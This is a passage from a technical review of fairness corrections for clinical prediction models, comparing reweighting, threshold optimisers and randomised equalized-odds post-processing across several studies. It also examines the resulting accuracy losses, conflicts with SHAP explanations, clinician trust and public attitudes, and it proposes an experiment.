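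Dropout was more common among Black patients (60%) than White patients (53%), and the models exaggerated the difference. The gaps and ratios in the study imply that gradient boosting flagged roughly 70% of Black patients and 44% of White patients, including about 79% and 56% of those who dropped out and about 57% and 30% of those who did not. Removing race, ethnicity and age from the inputs barely changed the models' accuracy and did not close the gaps.

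The researchers then tried three corrections. Reweighting gives more influence in training to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Constrained training limits how much error rates may differ between groups while the model learns. The threshold optimiser applies the 2016 method of Hardt and colleagues to the scores. The table gives the percentage-point difference in false positive rates between Black and White patients for the dropout prediction.

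| Model | No correction | Reweighting | Constrained training | Threshold optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | not usable | 19.9 |

Only reweighting is certain to avoid random predictions for new patients. The threshold optimiser randomises some predictions whenever fixed thresholds cannot match the groups' error rates, and constrained training produces a random mixture of several models. A clinic that retrains its model to avoid random predictions could therefore still get them. The figures for the optimiser combine fixed and random decisions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on randomisation.

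For gradient boosting, the optimiser brought both groups to a false positive rate of about 38%. Over the whole dataset, that would mean roughly 4,400 fewer false alarms among Black patients and 10,000 to 12,000 more among White patients, who make up 84% of the records. But a rule that uses only the score and the group can't reduce a group's false alarms without also finding fewer of its true cases, so the corrected model must have missed more of the Black patients who went on to drop out. Those patients lost something useful if a flag brings a phone call and a bus pass, though some may prefer not to be flagged if it brings closer supervision of their doses.

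In some comparisons, both groups had more false positives after correction. The researchers report that the optimiser often narrowed gaps by worsening both error rates in every group they compared. In a separate test of gradient boosting on combinations of race, age and ethnicity, all three corrections lowered the average false positive rate. The two findings are compatible because an average over subgroups can fall while the rate for the largest subgroup rises.

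When a model predicts whether a patient will stay more than 180 days, a false positive is a patient wrongly expected to stay, who may get no extra help. Patients over 55 had false positive rates 33 to 46 percentage points higher than younger patients, so without a correction the clinic would overlook many older people who were about to leave. With gradient boosting, the lowest false positive rate among the age groups was 17% of the highest before the optimiser was applied and 96% after. The correction would probably help older patients, whom the model had served worst, while adding wrong predictions about younger ones.

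The optimiser failed on the neural network. For dropout, it cut the racial gap in false alarms only from 28 to 20 points, and for long stays it left a gap of 37 points between age groups. The researchers suggest that neural networks tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves few useful thresholds. This doesn't explain the failure well, because the method can also use random draws, which can equalise the rates even when the model gives only yes-or-no flags. Extreme scores should make the corrected predictions less accurate, but they shouldn't make the correction fail.

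Something else probably contributed to the 20-point gap. Unlike the other models, the network was tuned on the same validation records that the researchers used to fit the correction, but this alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. The network's results also varied much more than the other models' across the ten training runs. A clinic can't rely on the method's guarantee without checking the result on new patients.

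### Comparisons of several corrections

*Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of changing a finished model's output, using three kinds of model, four medical datasets (on diabetes, heart disease, depression and use of health services), four non-medical datasets and simulated data.

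Equalized odds post-processing greatly narrowed the gaps between groups but caused a large drop in predictive performance. Two methods that don't use randomness reduced the gaps and left balanced accuracy almost unchanged. One was reject option classification. The other lowers the threshold for the worse-served group until its sensitivity matches that of the whole population. The calibrated version of equalized odds post-processing moderately reduced performance, left the sensitivity gap unchanged, and widened the combined gap in both error rates.

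Dang and colleagues describe equalized odds post-processing as a search for the best thresholds, but they ran IBM's code, which reverses some flags at random. Their comparison is therefore partly between random changes and fixed thresholds. The methods also had different goals, because the two that lost less accuracy aimed only at equal sensitivity. The random method's extra loss of accuracy comes partly from matching false alarm rates as well. Some of it may also come from closing the gap more completely, since Cruz and Hardt found that earlier comparisons were skewed by methods closing the gap to different degrees.

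Corrections generally reduce accuracy more on the medical datasets than on the others. Dang and colleagues point to the imbalance in medical data, where one outcome is usually much more common than the other. A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a condition affects 5% of 1,000 patients, and the model finds 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. If the correction randomly flags one in seven of the remaining patients, it adds about 122 false alarms on average and finds between one and two more ill patients.

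The methods that lost little accuracy sometimes widened gaps between groups they were not meant to correct. Dang and colleagues corrected models for one characteristic, such as sex, and then checked the gaps for others, such as race. Reject option classification widened the combined gap in error rates for another characteristic in 36% of cases, and the adjusted threshold did so in 18%. Serious harm of this kind was more common in the medical datasets. For example, if a hospital lowers the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.4, and more White women than women of other races have scores in that range, the change helps White women most and can open a gap between races.

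The random method mostly narrowed the gaps for other characteristics, probably because it shrinks differences between subgroups within each group. Within a group, the new sensitivity equals g + (k − g) × the old one, where k is the chance that a patient keeps a flag and g is the chance of gaining one, so any difference between two subgroups is multiplied by k − g. In the earlier example k was 5/7 and g was 1/7, so if sensitivity in group A were 14 points higher for men than for women, the gap would shrink to 8 points. The hospital would be wrong to count this as a second success, because the gap narrows only as the predictions become less informative for both sexes.

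### FAIR-CARE's seven health datasets

Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, tested twelve corrections on seven health datasets with six kinds of model, using eleven fairness measures. Four of the corrections change a finished model's output. Equalized odds post-processing and its calibrated version use randomness, the threshold optimiser sometimes does, and reject option classification does not. The researchers counted a measure as satisfied when the two groups differed by less than 0.15.

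Equalized odds post-processing satisfied more of the measures than the other three output corrections in most comparisons, but two of the results show a loss of accuracy.

| Prediction and groups | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 score before | F1 score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease, women and men | 83.7% | 82.7% | 0.740 | 0.722 |
| Death from AIDS, white and non-white patients | 88.6% | 84.4% | 0.729 | 0.636 |

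In the AIDS data, the correction raised the number of fairness measures satisfied from five to ten when the researchers compared the groups by subtracting one's value from the other's. Accuracy fell by only four points, but it mostly reflects predictions for survivors, because just 23% of patients died. Sensitivity fell from 69% to 61%. Per 1,000 patients, the corrected model would miss about 18 more deaths and raise about 21 more false alarms. These figures combine both racial groups, so they do not show which group lost more.

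The corrections that improved fairness most lowered accuracy and the F1 score by about 0.1 on average across the study, but the largest fall in accuracy with equalized odds post-processing was 0.7, or 70 percentage points. Criscuolo and colleagues do not trace the cause, but it may lie in IBM's code, which considers only the difference between the false and true positive rates. If a model is no better than guessing in one group, flagging nobody and flagging everybody have the same value, and the code can return either. In the sepsis and stroke datasets, where only 4% and 5% of patients had the outcome, flagging everybody would make almost every prediction wrong. The code also stopped with a division by zero when a group had too few patients, so the researchers had to divide the data into fewer parts.

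The study's uncorrected models for predicting readmission among 73,450 diabetes patients in American hospitals satisfied at least nine of the eleven fairness measures. Their accuracy ranged from 54% to 62%, while always predicting the more common outcome would be right 57% of the time. Criscuolo and colleagues take the result as evidence that good performance need not come at the expense of fairness, but it is weak support because models that can barely tell patients apart have little chance to work better for one group than another.

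In a smaller comparison, *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025) also found that the best method depends on the disease. A training-time method improved the fairness measure by 95% for breast cancer without lowering accuracy. Reweighting worked best for stroke, and reject option classification improved fairness by almost 50% for Alzheimer's disease. In many other cases, improving fairness lowered accuracy. Applying corrections at several stages did not reliably help.

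### What the reviews can establish

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, most of them about racial bias. Thirty reported that their method worked, three that it failed, and two that it had no effect. All the failures involved either design choices, such as whether to include race, or recalibrating the output.

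These numbers are a poor guide to which methods work. Each study set its own standard for success, and none involved patients or doctors in deciding how large an improvement would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Their classification of at least one study is also doubtful. They list the care-management study by Obermeyer and colleagues as one of two with no effect, although changing the label in that study greatly reduced the disparity.

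The review contains even less evidence on random changes. Seven of the 35 studies recalibrated their output, and one used the calibrated version of equalized odds. The review's table of techniques does not list the ordinary version. None of the studies tested a correction in a working clinic, so their evidence about lost accuracy comes entirely from predictions. Doctors might reduce the resulting harm by overriding bad flags, or increase it if they stop trusting the model.

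*Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a scoping review from January 2025, describes gains from changing the data. In a study of postpartum depression among women on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, reweighting the data reduced bias between Black and White women more than leaving out race did.

### The case against levelling down

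The philosopher Derek Parfit used levelling down, which harms the better-off and helps nobody, as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, he argued, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one respect, and many people find that absurd.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that research on fair machine learning has adopted strict equality by default, without defending it, because a gap between two numbers is easy to measure and reduce. A smaller gap then counts as progress even if every group's results have got worse, which in medicine can mean missed cancers. The paper also describes harms that accuracy figures don't measure, such as stigma and a loss of solidarity between groups when one group's care gets worse in the name of helping another that gains nothing.

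They argue that researchers rarely measure or report enough to justify levelling down, though they do not claim that it is always wrong. The evidence above largely supports this criticism. The opioid study is unusual in describing how each group's error rates changed. Averages like those in FAIR-CARE don't show whether a correction helped one group at another's expense or harmed both.

Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group. If a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 75% in the earlier example with scores, it can meet that standard by lowering only group B's threshold. This adds 128 false alarms, all in group B. The burden shifts from the better-served group to healthy members of the worse-served group, which is also the group that benefits. Group A may still be worse off, because the extra alerts will compete for the same doctors' time.

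Defenders of equalized odds can cite Hardt and colleagues' argument that a loss to the better-served group gives the hospital a reason to improve the model for everyone. On this view, levelling down is temporary, and a minimum standard is weaker because the pressure to improve stops once every group reaches it. This defense depends on the hospital actually improving the model. The studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed include no example of this, since none of them put a correction into use.

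### Why some corrections cost very little

Levelling down can be avoided. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Each had too few places for everyone who might benefit and used a model to choose whom to serve. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group. This substantially reduced the gaps between groups and hardly changed accuracy. The result held across different programme and group sizes, and over time.

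New York's public hospitals got a similar result with group thresholds for asthma, while keeping lost accuracy and extra alerts within limits they had set. Differences between the corrections explain much of the disagreement between these findings and the losses that Dang and colleagues measured.

The loss of accuracy depends partly on whether the hospital can use the scores. Suppose a programme has a fixed number of places and moves some of them from group A to group B. If the scores are calibrated and both groups start with the same threshold, the last patient to get a place in A and the first to miss one in B have almost the same risk, so exchanging them loses almost no accuracy. Each further exchange involves patients whose risks differ slightly more, say by another 0.2 percentage points.

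If a hospital has only yes-or-no flags, it must take places from randomly chosen flagged patients in A and give them to randomly chosen unflagged patients in B. At the error rates in the earlier example, where 20% of each group was ill, 67% of the patients who lose places are ill, compared with 11% of those who gain them.

| Places moved from A to B | Fewer ill patients with a place, using thresholds | Fewer ill patients with a place, using random draws |
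| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 55.6 |

The accuracy lost also depends on the size of the gap, as the table shows. With thresholds, making ten times as many exchanges loses about a hundred times as much accuracy, so small gaps can be closed with very little loss but large ones cannot. With random draws, every exchange, including the first, loses the same amount. A study that begins with a gap of five points will therefore find a much smaller trade-off than one that begins with thirty, even if the method is the same.

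The last difference is whether the hospital equalises one error rate or both. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only the share of people in need whom the programme reached, which fixed thresholds can always do almost exactly. Equalising false positive rates as well loses little accuracy only if the score separates ill from healthy patients about equally well in each group. The opioid data seem to come close to meeting this condition. Before the correction, gradient boosting's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by about 22 points for Black patients and 25 points for White patients, so the model separated ill from healthy patients only slightly better in the White group. Most of the racial gap came from where the threshold fell in each group's scores, so separate thresholds could probably have closed most of it with little need for a random draw.

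If the score works much better for one group, the hospital has to give up that advantage, as it did for group A in the earlier example. The policy programmes avoided this loss because they did not try to equalise false alarms. A hospital planning to use equalized odds should first compare the groups' ROC curves, since the distance between them determines much of the loss in accuracy.

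## Effects on explanations and on trust

Random correction makes predictions less accurate, and it can also leave a prediction with an explanation that doesn't match it. Many clinical tools show doctors an explanation next to each prediction, often from a method called SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average output and calculates how much each feature of the patient's record moved the estimate up or down. The average and these amounts add up to the model's output for that patient. Post-processing doesn't change the model, so when a random draw reverses a patient's flag, SHAP still explains the original score.

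### When the reasons contradict the result

Suppose a model's average estimate is 20%. For one woman in group A, high lactate adds 35 points, low blood pressure adds 20 and her age subtracts 5, so the model estimates 70% and flags her. If the random draw then removes the flag, her doctor sees "not flagged" beside a chart in which almost everything points towards illness.

In the running example, this kind of contradiction would affect about 177 of the 1,000 patients in group A. There, 109 of the 280 flags (39%) would come with reasons for not flagging the patient, and 69 of the 720 patients without a flag (10%) would have a chart that supports a flag. The reasons and the result would always agree in group B, so doctors would find the model incoherent only for group A.

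Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, argue that explanations of single predictions are useful for health records because the features have clear meanings. A doctor who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can judge whether it is sensible. If the prediction had been randomly reversed, the doctor would find sensible reasons attached to the wrong result and would probably overrule it. The chart therefore reveals the original prediction, which the hospital has to hide for the correction to work.

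The software could explain the corrected prediction instead. In group A, a patient has a 5/7 chance of ending up with a flag if the model flagged her and a 1/7 chance if it did not, and the group average is 28%. If SHAP were applied to these chances within group A, it would multiply every feature's contribution by 4/7. The features that used to lift a flagged patient from the group average of 24% to 100% would now lift her from 28% to 71%. If she then lost her flag, the chart would need another entry of minus 71 points for the random draw, which is larger than the contribution of all the clinical features together. The explanation would be accurate, but it would give her doctor no reason to act on the result.

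The calibrated version has a similar problem. When the hospital replaces a patient's 90% estimate with her group's base rate of 20%, none of her features affects the number on the screen, so an accurate chart of their contributions would be blank. If the software still explained the original score, it would show contributions adding up to 90% beside an estimate of 20%. Fixed group thresholds avoid this mismatch because they leave the score unchanged, so the chart still explains it, and the flag follows from comparing it with the threshold.

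### What reviewers have concluded

In a review, Xu and colleagues describe the adjustments made in post-processing as "typically not explainable" and call this a practical challenge. They give this judgement in one sentence and cite no measurement for it. The description is reasonable for random reversals of predictions but too broad for fixed thresholds.

Other reviewers doubt that such corrections suit health care. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* that equalising fairness measures, including by changing a model's output, cannot address the inequities that shape medical data. Nigam Shah, who worked with Pfohl on the study of three hospital databases, warns in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* that with such fixes "you might actually make the algorithm worse for everybody". He would also consider keeping a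 person in charge of the decision, or abandoning the model. His team tested penalties applied during training, so his warning applies to randomised post-processing only by analogy.

Shah accepts some adjustment by group. He says that a common heart-risk calculator overestimates risk for East Asian patients, and that doctors often use a different cut-off from the usual 7.5% when prescribing them statins. Doctors can explain that adjustment to a patient because it corrects a known error in her estimated risk.

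### How a fairness constraint changed feature rankings

The closest measurement of the effect on explanations comes from Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. They used Fairlearn to impose equalized odds between Black and non-Black people during training, and compared each constrained model with an ordinary one. The models predicted urinary infection in feverish young children, reoffending (with the COMPAS data), and major bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants. They ranked each model's features by average SHAP contribution and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

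| Model | Urinary infection (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

With seven features, a correlation of 0.96 means that two neighbouring features swapped places. The explanations for the logistic regression therefore barely changed, while those for the neural networks changed considerably. For the network that predicted urinary infection, the explanations changed more for Black children (correlation 0.57) than for the others (0.75).

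Anderson and Visweswaran mark many of these rankings as significantly different, but their test cannot show this. It checks whether two rankings are related at all, and they treat a failure to prove a relationship as proof of a difference. With seven features, even a correlation of 0.89 fails their strictest test, while a correlation of 0.76 passes with 210 features. The correlations are more informative than the significance marks.

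The constraint narrowed the gaps in error rates, but on urinary infection it also made predictions much worse. The largest gap there fell from between 29 and 54 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 3 and 16. The accuracy of logistic regression dropped from 73% to 64%, about the same as a rule that flags no children. The neural network's recall (its true positive rate) fell from 0.53 to 0.01. The reported figures imply that it had found 73 of the 138 infections among the 387 test children and now found two. Its new feature ranking therefore describes a model that had almost stopped predicting infection.

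Almost nothing changed for bleeding risk, which Anderson and Visweswaran suggest may be because the dataset was larger. There is some reason to doubt this result. The logistic regression's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the 15,959 test records were bleeds, yet only about 560 of the 24,468 patients in the cohort (2.3%) bled. Most of the bleeds in the test set must therefore have been copies or synthetic records. If copies of the same patients were also in the training data, that would help explain why three of the four models were 98% or 99% accurate, which left almost no difference between groups' error rates to correct.

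The results on rankings do not apply to post-processing. A constraint during training produces a new score with new reasons, which SHAP can explain. Post-processing keeps the old score, so the rankings before and after would have a correlation of 1. That would look like a perfect result, even though 177 patients in group A would have explanations that contradict their displayed predictions. A hospital would need a different measure, such as the share of patients in each group with such contradictions.

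The lesson about small datasets probably carries over. The test set had only 387 children, and a network that flags about five of them is close to the "flag nobody" rule that post-processing can also return.

### How clinicians respond to wrong or unexplained advice

Clinicians say they want reasons for a model's predictions. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient before deciding whether to act. These are stated attitudes, and clinicians may behave differently when they use a prediction.

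In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, with AI recommendations that were deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than in correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They rejected 16% of the correct ones.

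This matters for randomised predictions because 149 of the 177 reversals in group A turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. If clinicians behaved as the participants did in this experiment, they would feel uneasy about many of the reversals but still accept a large share of them. However, the study was a small pilot in which more than half of the advice was wrong, and nobody verified the participants' professional credentials.

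Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) relied on AI much less. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. If doctors rarely follow the AI, randomly reversing its predictions would do little harm, but the correction would also do little to equalise the error rates of their decisions across groups.

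The way software presents a prediction also affects how people act on it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Participants showed no bias without AI advice. When a biased model recommended an action, they chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. A hospital therefore cannot assume that equal error rates in its flags will produce equal error rates in care.

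Mistakes can also reduce trust in later predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, describes studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw errors, even though the system was performing within expected limits. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) treats reliability as accuracy and consistency across situations, and cites earlier findings that trust falls quickly after errors and is hard to restore. A random correction makes group A's predictions less accurate and less consistent, so it is reasonable to expect some loss of trust. Nobody has measured how large the loss would be, or whether doctors would also stop trusting the unchanged predictions for group B.

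### Public attitudes to lotteries and group adjustments

Evidence on public attitudes comes mostly from questions about rationing. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half rated a lottery and half rated selection by a committee of expert physicians. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee. Support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile and 22 in France to 50 in the United States and 62 in India. The question may have favoured the committee by implying that experts could tell which nurses would benefit most.

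People often resist deciding by chance even when they see no stronger case for either option. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, described two crash victims who both needed the only intensive-care place. Among students asked to weigh the arguments, 59% thought the case for each victim equally strong, but only 17% of the other students, who had to choose, wanted to toss a coin. When the choice was who should get a donor kidney, the figures were 53% and 26%. For a choice between a concert and a play, students accepted the coin about as often as they judged the arguments equal. In another version of the crash, acceptance of the coin rose from 23% to 48% when the two doctors were in a firm deadlock.

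Random reversals lack the features that made chance more acceptable in these studies. The stakes are high, and the hospital is not choosing between two equally good answers, because it already has a more accurate prediction for the patient in group A. The survey by Meyer and colleagues is closer to this case because it concerned AI predictions, but its two models were also equally good. Participants disliked random choice, which won only 28% of its comparisons with other options, while a human expert won about 80%. Before seeing any options, more than 80% of those considering tumour detection or a preventive care plan suggested involving a person.

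Patients may also judge a correction mainly by how it affects them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), people who learned that an algorithm had decided against them rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale, a larger effect than telling participants that the algorithm's error rates were very biased between groups. The experiment was not about medicine, but it suggests that equal error rates would be little comfort to a patient whose flag the correction had removed.

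Adjusting care by race has limited support. In *Race and resource allocation*, a 2022 survey in the United States and Britain, fewer than 15% of respondents gave priority for ventilators to patients from a racial minority, although a large minority accepted race as a tie-break for vaccines. The groups that a correction is meant to help may not trust the model to begin with. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Black respondents were less likely than others to choose an AI system.

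### An experiment on randomised predictions

None of these studies showed clinicians or patients a prediction that a fairness correction had reversed at random, and there seems to be no published experiment that did. The repeated cases used by Choudhury and colleagues would be a good starting point. Researchers could take past patients with known outcomes from two groups, and randomly assign doctors and nurses to see one of five sets of predictions:

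- the original model's flags
- flags after the random correction, with no mention of it
- the same flags, with a notice that the hospital changes some of them at random
- flags from fixed thresholds that narrow the same gap
- flags from a fixed model that is as inaccurate for group A as the random correction

The last set is needed because clinicians might trust the corrected flags less simply because more of them are wrong. Comparing it with the second and third sets would separate this effect from the effect of randomness. Half of the participants in each set would also see SHAP charts, and a few patients would appear twice so that their random flags would sometimes disagree.

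The main outcome should be the error rates of the clinicians' own decisions in each group, with their trust ratings as a second measure. If those who saw the charts overruled most of the reversals, the correction would have failed. With the flip probabilities from the running example, about seven of 40 patients from group A would have their predictions reversed, so 100 clinicians in one set would make about 700 decisions on reversed predictions.

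Patients would need a separate survey. Each respondent would read about an ill patient whom the hospital sent home without a flag. In one version the model had failed to detect her illness, in another her group had a stricter threshold, and in a third the hospital had removed her flag at random. Each respondent should see only one version, as in the study by Thomas and colleagues, so that the others do not influence the answer. The researchers would ask how fair the decision was and whether the respondent would still use that hospital, and they would recruit enough people from both groups to compare the groups' answers.
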